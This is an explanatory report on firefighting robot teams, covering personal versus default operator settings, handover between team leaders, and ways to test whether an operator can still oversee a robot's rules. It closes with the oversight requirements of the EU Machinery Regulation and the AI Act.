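If someone using a robot arm at home is more satisfied with a particular setting, that may be a good enough reason to accept a longer path. A search team leader's choice also affects the crew and anyone trapped in the building, so her preference is a weaker reason to use a setting that slows the search.

### Settings that people like and settings that help

People respond well to rules they have written themselves. In *SRL Proxemics*, Zhou, Takashita and colleagues (2026) had 18 people pass cups and sort packages using a pair of robotic arms strapped to their backs. A hidden operator moved the arms, following either a standard script or the participant's own rules. The participants' rules covered where the arms could go, how they should approach and when they needed permission.

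Participants' median trust score was 5.42 out of 7 when the robot arms followed the participants' own rules, compared with 4.18 under the standard script. Perceived safety was also higher with their own rules, at 3.33 out of 5 compared with 3.00. Their skin showed a weaker stress response as an arm approached, but not while it was handing something over, holding it or withdrawing. However, participants rated the arms as more intelligent under the standard script.

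The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from fitting the rules to each person. Before using their own rules, participants watched the arms move, criticised them and refined the rules until they were satisfied. This rehearsal alone could have made the arms less alarming. Giving some people a stranger's rules after the same rehearsal would have helped separate the two effects. Zhou and colleagues also studied each person in only one session and didn't report whether personal rules improved task performance.

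Many of the personal rules were also similar. Seventeen of the 18 participants wanted the arms to stay about an arm's length from their face. A standard script with that limit might have given most people much of the same reassurance. Other rules depended on circumstances. Eight participants said they would let an arm come closer to their torso if they were busy and needed it to hand them something.

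*The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style* (Kap, 2022) measured performance in a simulated search and rescue. Forty-six students and recent graduates led the mission with robots that explained their decisions and advice. Half received explanations adapted to the role of team leader, and the rest received explanations in randomly chosen styles.

| | Random styles | Adapted styles | Significant difference? |
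|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (out of 7) | 4.84 | 5.32 | Yes |
| Ease of understanding (out of 7) | 5.33 | 5.99 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with explanations (out of 7) | 5.07 | 5.87 | Yes |
| Times participants followed advice | 6.2 | 4.7 | Yes |
| Survivors saved | 34.4% | 36.2% | No |
| Situation awareness (out of 100) | 82.1 | 83.9 | No |

People liked the adapted explanations more, but didn't save significantly more survivors or know significantly more about the situation. They also said they trusted the robot more, but they followed its advice less often. That could mean the explanations helped them judge the advice.

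With 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. The experiment also tested only a mild form of adaptation. In a preliminary survey, 21 people ranked five types of explanation. For a team leader, the type that named the main reason for a decision, such as a large obstacle blocking an entrance, came first in every situation. Kap alternated it with the runner-up for each situation for variety. The experiment therefore compared popular explanations with a random mixture, and nobody received explanations chosen for them personally.

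### When a preference costs time or awareness

Research on scheduling has examined the conflict between preferences and efficiency more directly. *Coordination of Human-Robot Teaming with Human Task Preferences* (Gombolay, Huang and Shah, 2015) found that people preferred working with a robot that considered which tasks they liked. This preference might weaken, however, if honouring it made the team less efficient. *Computational Design of Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming that Considers Human Factors* (Gombolay et al., 2017) found that people's situation awareness fell as the robot took over more of the scheduling decisions.

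How much an operator's preference delays the team depends on what else the team is waiting for. Suppose the team leader likes to drive ground robot 1 through the laboratory herself, which takes 12 minutes, while the robot would take eight alone. Ground robot 2 needs nine minutes to search the offices, and the crew can enter once both robots have finished. If the robots start together, her preference delays the crew by three minutes.

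If both robots work alone, the crew waits nine minutes. If she drives the laboratory robot, it waits 12. Her preference for driving adds four minutes to the laboratory search but only three to the crew's wait. If the office search took 13 minutes, her driving wouldn't delay the crew. Scheduling software could use this to offer her the joystick when driving wouldn't delay the crew, and otherwise show her how long the delay would be.

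The effect on her awareness is harder to measure in minutes. By driving, she learns the laboratory's layout and contents, which may be worth three minutes if the crew has to go there. But she also gives the other robot little attention for 12 minutes. A team leader who prefers to delegate everything may finish the search faster but know less about it.

### Personal settings and common settings

The best argument for personal settings is that operators differ. The TRADR team leaders, for example, differed over how to set their work agreements. Experience also changes how useful a person's interventions are, so a novice may need more requests for help than an expert. People who dislike a system's messages may ignore them or stop using the robots, even if the default settings are well designed.

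Common settings make training and handover easier. Suppose the relief team leader takes over and receives no messages for ten minutes. If the robots report each room as soon as they finish it, they haven't finished any in that time, but if they report in batches, they may have finished six. He could easily misread the silence if he didn't notice that he had inherited someone else's settings.

A brigade also has to test the combinations of settings it allows. Three settings with two options each produce eight combinations, which it could try out in a few exercises. Six settings with three options each produce 729, so most team leaders would be using a combination that nobody had tested.

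On present evidence, a shared default with a few personal settings seems better than either extreme. None of these studies showed that fitting autonomy settings to an individual improved a team's performance, so personal settings should be limited to those whose drawbacks the brigade can measure and accept. Differences between roles deserve more weight, since the firefighters gave clear reasons for them and a role's settings can pass to whoever takes over.

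### A procedure for two team leaders

Suppose the team leader wants to hear about each room as soon as a robot has searched it, because she marks it on a paper plan. The man who takes over from her spends most of his time on the radio and wants as few interruptions as possible. A month before the solvent leak, their brigade decides how far to fit the settings to each of them.

The brigade begins by testing the default. Several team leaders try two versions in exercises, half starting with each, and the brigade compares how quickly they help a stuck robot and how well they know which rooms are clear. It also asks for their opinions, but doesn't choose the default by vote, since people may favour the version they are used to.

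The brigade then offers three choices with two options each and fixes everything that protects people from immediate danger.

| Setting | Default | Team leader | Relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms searched | Together, before each update to the commander | One at a time | Default |
| Robot stuck in a safe place | Sound when a call ends, or after 60 seconds | Default | Silent icon |
| Wording | Event and reason | Default | Event only, with the reason one tap away |
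| Robot retreats from gas | On the map at once, with place and reading | Fixed | Fixed |
| Person on a roof, or vapour near the crew | At once, with sound | Fixed | Fixed |

These personal settings change only what appears on the leader's own screen, not what the robots do, when the robots must ask about a door, or what the crew hears. The software also records whether each person chose a setting or left it at the default, so the brigade won't mistake an unchanged default for a popular choice.

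The default would produce 14 messages in an hour with 24 rooms searched, six stuck robots, four retreats from gas and an update to the commander every 15 minutes. The relief would also get 14, six of them silent. The team leader would get 34, or one every 106 seconds, and she should see that figure before she decides.

Each leader then spends half an exercise with the default and half with personal settings. She starts with the default and he starts with his own settings. Afterwards they review results like these, which are invented:

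| | Team leader, default | Team leader, own settings | Relief, default | Relief, own settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to help a stuck robot (seconds) | 35 | 60 | 40 | 150 |
| Rooms correctly identified as clear or not, out of 12 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 8 |

With her own settings, the team leader knows more about the building but takes 25 seconds longer to help each stuck robot. If six robots get stuck an hour, the delays add up to two and a half minutes of lost robot time per hour. The brigade might reasonably let her keep the settings and use the next exercise to check that her better knowledge of the building wasn't luck.

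Under the relief operator's settings, the robots lose 11 minutes of working time an hour, and he doesn't know the rooms any better. The silent icon probably causes the delay, but he also changed the wording, so the exercise can't prove it. The brigade restores the sound, lets him keep the short wording and tests that combination next time. He may still prefer the silent icon, but the delay would mainly affect people waiting for rescue.

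At 15:30 on the day of the leak, the relief operator accepts control of the robots and his settings replace hers. His screen shows every room searched so far and when the next report on rooms will arrive, which is 15:45. If he had no saved settings, the software would use the brigade's default rather than her settings, because he has trained with the default and may never have seen hers.

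## Testing whether the operator still has oversight

When the relief operator takes over at 15:30, the brigade can easily check that his screen works, but it is harder to tell whether he would notice that one of the robots' rules was causing harm.

Overseeing a robot that follows rules means being able to say which rules are active, predict what the robot will do under them, and notice and correct a rule that works badly. An operator can lack any one of these abilities and still have the others. He might know that the door rule is active but wrongly expect the robot to ask before raising a roller shutter. Or he might predict every action correctly and still not notice that one of them is leaving people behind.

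### A measure for each ability

To test the first ability, a researcher can pause a simulation without warning, blank the screen and ask which rules are active. Psychologists call this a freeze probe. With six rules and four pauses, the operator gives 24 answers, and a simple score allows for guessing:

(right − wrong) / total

Someone who guesses gets about 12 of the 24 answers right and scores about zero, while someone who gets 21 right scores (21 − 3) / 24, or 75%. About half the rules should be active at each pause, since otherwise people could score well by always answering "not active".

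To test prediction, the researcher describes a new situation and asks the operator what the robot will do. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) used a similar task. People read a robot's judgement of one moral dilemma, then rated how likely it was to reach each of four judgements about another. They were told to answer regardless of their own opinion. The same instruction is useful here, because an operator who dislikes a rule may otherwise answer with what the robot ought to do. The rule should change the robot's behaviour in at least half the situations. A robot stops at a wall with or without the door rule, so an operator can predict that it will stop without knowing the rule.

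The researcher can time noticing from when a rule first does harm until the operator reports it. *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (Senaratne, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar measure, the delay between a robot needing help and the person realising it. To assess correction, the researcher checks whether the operator chose the right rule and whether the proposed change removes the harm when the simulation runs again. Changes to good rules should count against the operator, because switching off every rule would also remove the bad one.

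### Why other scores can't replace these measures

Suppose the brigade has a rule, written in January, that a ground robot skips any room above 35°C to protect its electronics. On a June afternoon, the sun heats six of the 24 offices on a floor past that limit, and the robot skips them. At 90 seconds a room, it finishes in 27 minutes instead of 36, so a brigade that judged searches by speed would record an improvement.

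Counting casualties helps less than one might expect. If two people are in different rooms chosen at random, the chance that neither is in a skipped room is

18/24 × 17/23 ≈ 55%

More than half the time, the robot would find everyone and the rule would look harmless.

Trust ratings have a different problem, which is that an operator who doesn't know about the skipped rooms has no reason to trust the robot less. In Kap's experiment, adapted explanations raised trust and satisfaction without significantly improving participants' knowledge of the situation. Asking people to rate their own awareness isn't much better. Senaratne and colleagues point out that people remember a mission imperfectly and judge their awareness against their own idea of good awareness.

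Researchers also study "meaningful human control", the idea that people should stay in control of autonomous systems and therefore morally responsible for what those systems do. For *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (2024), Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman held a 90-minute online focus group with five experts who had published on the subject. The experts discussed a firefighting robot that passes morally sensitive decisions to its operator and makes the rest itself. If the robot wrongly keeps a sensitive decision, the operator should step in. The hit rate here is the share of such cases in which she does, and the rest are misses.

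Most of the experts said that an outcome, good or bad, doesn't prove whether a person was in control, since a person in full control can still make a mistake. They all took misses caused by overload as a sign that control was lacking. They also wanted to know why an operator had missed something, because a beginner may need training while an overloaded operator may need fewer messages. Verhagen and colleagues therefore propose combining freeze probes and hit rates with an interview afterwards. They had not yet tried the method, and the focus group included no firefighters, so the study is better as a source of ideas than as evidence that the method works.

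A team leader who took back every decision from the robot could reach a hit rate of 100%, but she would have no time left to direct her crew by radio. For someone in her role, it is hard to accept the view of two of the experts that needless interventions are fairly unimportant.

Verhagen and colleagues' advice to keep the separate scores is more convincing. In their example, an overloaded operator gets a worse final score than a beginner, even though the overloaded operator has only one weakness to fix and the beginner has three. Averaging the scores for the three oversight abilities would hide the same kind of difference.

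### How operators lose track

Senaratne and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had worked repeatedly with robots, in jobs ranging from search and rescue to apple picking. Eleven described acting too late because they had been slow to realise that something needed attention, eleven described doing the wrong thing because they had misunderstood the situation, and nine described missing a necessary action. One person thought a robot had broken down when it was only planning its next move. Another sent a robot back to a door that had been open earlier and found it shut.

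All 16 said that the awareness they needed changed during a mission, so quizzing the team leader on all 36 of her robots' rules would be unfair. A freeze probe should cover the rules that could matter in the next few minutes.

Greater robot autonomy usually reduced how much people needed to know. Two participants who had used mixed-initiative control said that it sometimes increased it, because they had to notice each switch, decide whether it was right and occasionally fight the robot for control. Rules that change during work may add a similar burden, though the interviews didn't cover them.

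Fourteen of the 16 participants worked in robotics research or engineering, and none considered themselves a beginner, so fire officers might lose track more often. The interviews also can't reveal failures that the participants never noticed, which are the main worry with a harmful rule. Finding those failures requires an experiment in which the researchers know beforehand what is wrong.

### An experiment with one harmful rule

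Participants would answer radio calls while supervising two simulated ground robots that follow six rules, including the warm-room rule. Half the participants could edit the rules during the search, and the rest could not. Within each half, some would receive messages that report only the event, such as "ground robot 1 has moved on to room 14". The others would receive messages that also give the rule, the temperature and the limit, such as "ground robot 1 has moved on to room 14: warm-room rule, room 13 at 37°C, limit 35°C".

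Everyone would use the same form to report a problem and propose a rule change. The change would take effect at once in the editable groups, while in the fixed groups it would go to headquarters for review after the mission. Researchers could then score corrections in all four groups. The form should offer every group the same choices, because *Don't blame me* (2026) found that the number of actions available to an overseer affected accuracy, decision time and how responsible people felt.

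The researchers should first run the simulation without participants to confirm that the rule causes the expected harm. Jiang and colleagues similarly ran their robot alone before their outdoor experiment to find where it performed poorly. Participants should also see the same recorded events until they first intervene, as in Jiang and colleagues' tunnel study. Otherwise, some would have more chances than others to spot the skipped rooms.

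Each participant should be in only one of the four groups, because someone who has found one harmful rule will look for another. This requires more participants than putting everyone through all four conditions. With 40 people per group, the experiment would have nearly a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 60% in the share who notice the harm.

Order still matters within a session, so each participant could search three different buildings, with the order of the buildings varied. The warm rooms would appear in the second search for half of each group and in the third for the other half, which would show whether practice or tiredness affects how often people notice the harm. A freeze probe that asks about rules may prompt people to start watching the rules, so half of each group should get no questions until ten minutes after the robot first skips a room. If the half questioned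 earlier notices the harm more often, the questions probably helped.

### How much training participants need

Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2019), in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, tested how quickly performance settles. Twenty people drove a simulated robot to a victim and back five times, with sensor noise and a distracting second task. Ten used operator-only switching and ten used mixed-initiative control. All had trained for 20 to 25 minutes and passed an obstacle course without a collision.

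| | First run (seconds) | Fifth run (seconds) | Expert (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator-only switching | 290.8 | 280.1 | 273 |
| Mixed-initiative control | 291.5 | 281.6 | 272 |

After about 75 minutes, participants had closed only 50% to 60% of the gap to the expert. Chiou and colleagues concluded that performance had not yet levelled off. The size of the remaining gap is uncertain because the expert was one of the experimenters and did only one run under each arrangement. However, the improvement between the first and fifth runs was statistically significant in both groups.

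Even a ten-second improvement can distort a comparison between two designs. Chiou and colleagues say that learning accounted for part of mixed-initiative control's advantage in their earlier maze simulation. Here, both groups had equal practice, and neither arrangement was significantly faster.

They recommend giving each person no more than three arrangements and varying the order, because people keep learning or get bored. The four-group experiment avoids that problem, but its participants still need enough training. Participants could practise until their times stop improving over several runs, but that may take longer than most experiments allow. The TRADR firefighters had not mastered their system after a full day.

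All participants should also practise editing rules, even those whose rules will later be fixed. Otherwise, the groups that can edit rules would get an extra lesson in how the rules work. Before the first search, participants should pass a quiz with the rules in front of them, so that if they later fail a freeze probe, the researchers will know that they once understood the rules.

Participants in Chiou and colleagues' study knew that sensor noise and distractions were coming, but not exactly when. In the proposed experiment, participants shouldn't know that a rule is harmful until the researchers tell them afterwards.

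### What the results could mean

These results are invented:

| | Fixed rules, event only | Fixed rules, rule named | Editable rules, event only | Editable rules, rule named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for identifying active rules | 35% | 65% | 40% | 70% |
| Robot's actions predicted correctly | 50% | 65% | 55% | 70% |
| People who noticed the harm within ten minutes, out of 40 | 12 | 24 | 14 | 26 |
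| People who proposed a change that works | 6 | 20 | 7 | 22 |
| People who proposed changing a sound rule | 5 | 4 | 15 | 6 |
| Time to finish the floor (minutes) | 27 | 29 | 27 | 31 |
| Trust in the robots (out of 7) | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 5.1 |

Naming the rule roughly doubles the number of people who notice the harm, whether or not they can edit the rules. Letting people edit the rules raises that number by only two in each case, which could easily be chance.

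The group with editable rules and event-only messages trusted the robots most and tied for the fastest search, but 15 of its members changed a sound rule. They could see that something was wrong, guessed at the cause and were able to edit the rules based on that guess. A brigade that compared designs only on speed and trust would miss these mistakes and choose this design.

Other patterns would point to different remedies:

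| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the rule helps only people who can edit | People read the name only when they can act on it | Give people with fixed rules a quick way to get one changed |
| Editing helps even with event-only messages | Working on the rules keeps them in mind | Have operators review the rules before each search |
| People identify rules and predict actions well but miss the harm | They aren't comparing the robot's behaviour with the goal of the search | Show skipped rooms on the map |
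| People notice the harm but blame the wrong rule | The messages don't make the cause clear | Add the reading and the limit |
| Almost everyone notices, or almost nobody does | The harm is too obvious or too well hidden | Change the planted rule and repeat the test |

The first pattern would be harder to establish than a simple benefit from naming the rule. It depends on a difference between two differences, so detecting an effect of the same size takes about twice as many people per group.

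A brigade could use a smaller version of this test in its own training. It can't pause events in a real building, but an instructor playing the commander could radio the team leader and ask which robots will currently open a door without her approval. She would have to answer questions like that at a real fire.

### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. It exempts machinery specially designed for the police or the military but not machinery for fire brigades, so it should cover new ground robots like those at the plant. Aviation law may cover the drone instead.

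The regulation defines a supervisor as the person responsible for supervising autonomous mobile machinery. Its requirements mostly concern what manufacturers must build, including what the supervisor must be able to see and do. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively.

| Provision | What it requires | Ability it touches |
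|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.2.5 | If modes need different safeguards or procedures, each selector position is clearly identifiable and matches one mode | Saying what is active, but for modes only |
| Annex III, 1.1.6 | Where relevant, certain machines tell operators what they are going to do and why | Predicting |
| Annex III, 3.2.4, on information | The supervisor has a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation and movement, and gets alerts about dangers that need intervention | Noticing |
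| Annex III, 3.2.4, on control | The supervisor can remotely stop or start the machine, or move it to a safe position and state | Correcting an action, but not a rule |
| Annex III, 1.2.1 | The design prevents changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard | Limits correcting |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it | Predicting, noticing and correcting |

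None of these provisions explicitly requires a list of active rules. The requirement for a machine to explain its plans comes closest to the messages in the experiment. However, it covers only machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work at varying levels of autonomy, so it may not apply to a robot that follows fixed written rules.

The limits on the supervisor's controls are harder to reconcile with adjustable rules. Under 3.2.4, the remote supervisory function may only let the supervisor stop the robot, start it or move it to safety. A team leader who wants to change the door rule would therefore need a separate control, and the manufacturer would have to block any setting that could create a hazard. That supports locking the rule for the solvent store. It's less clear that the regulation would stop somebody from writing the warm-room rule, since the danger there comes from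 an unfinished search rather than from the robot.

Section 3.2.4 also prevents a machine from operating when its supervisory function isn't active. Under a strict reading, a robot could have to stop when it loses its radio link, even if its gas rule would have brought it out of the building.

The regulation requires some machines to record safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. These records could support the rule log that operators need, but they are required only to demonstrate compliance to the authorities, so a manufacturer could meet the requirement without showing the team leader anything.

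The AI Act's oversight duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It also changed how the duties apply to machinery, by requiring the European Commission to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and will cover only high-risk AI, such as some safety components. Software that only makes a search more efficient would probably not be covered.

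The Commission must reflect the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14, in these additions. It doesn't have to reflect Article 26, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Workplace safety law may fill part of that gap, but a brigade could still have a compliant robot and an operator who can't oversee it.
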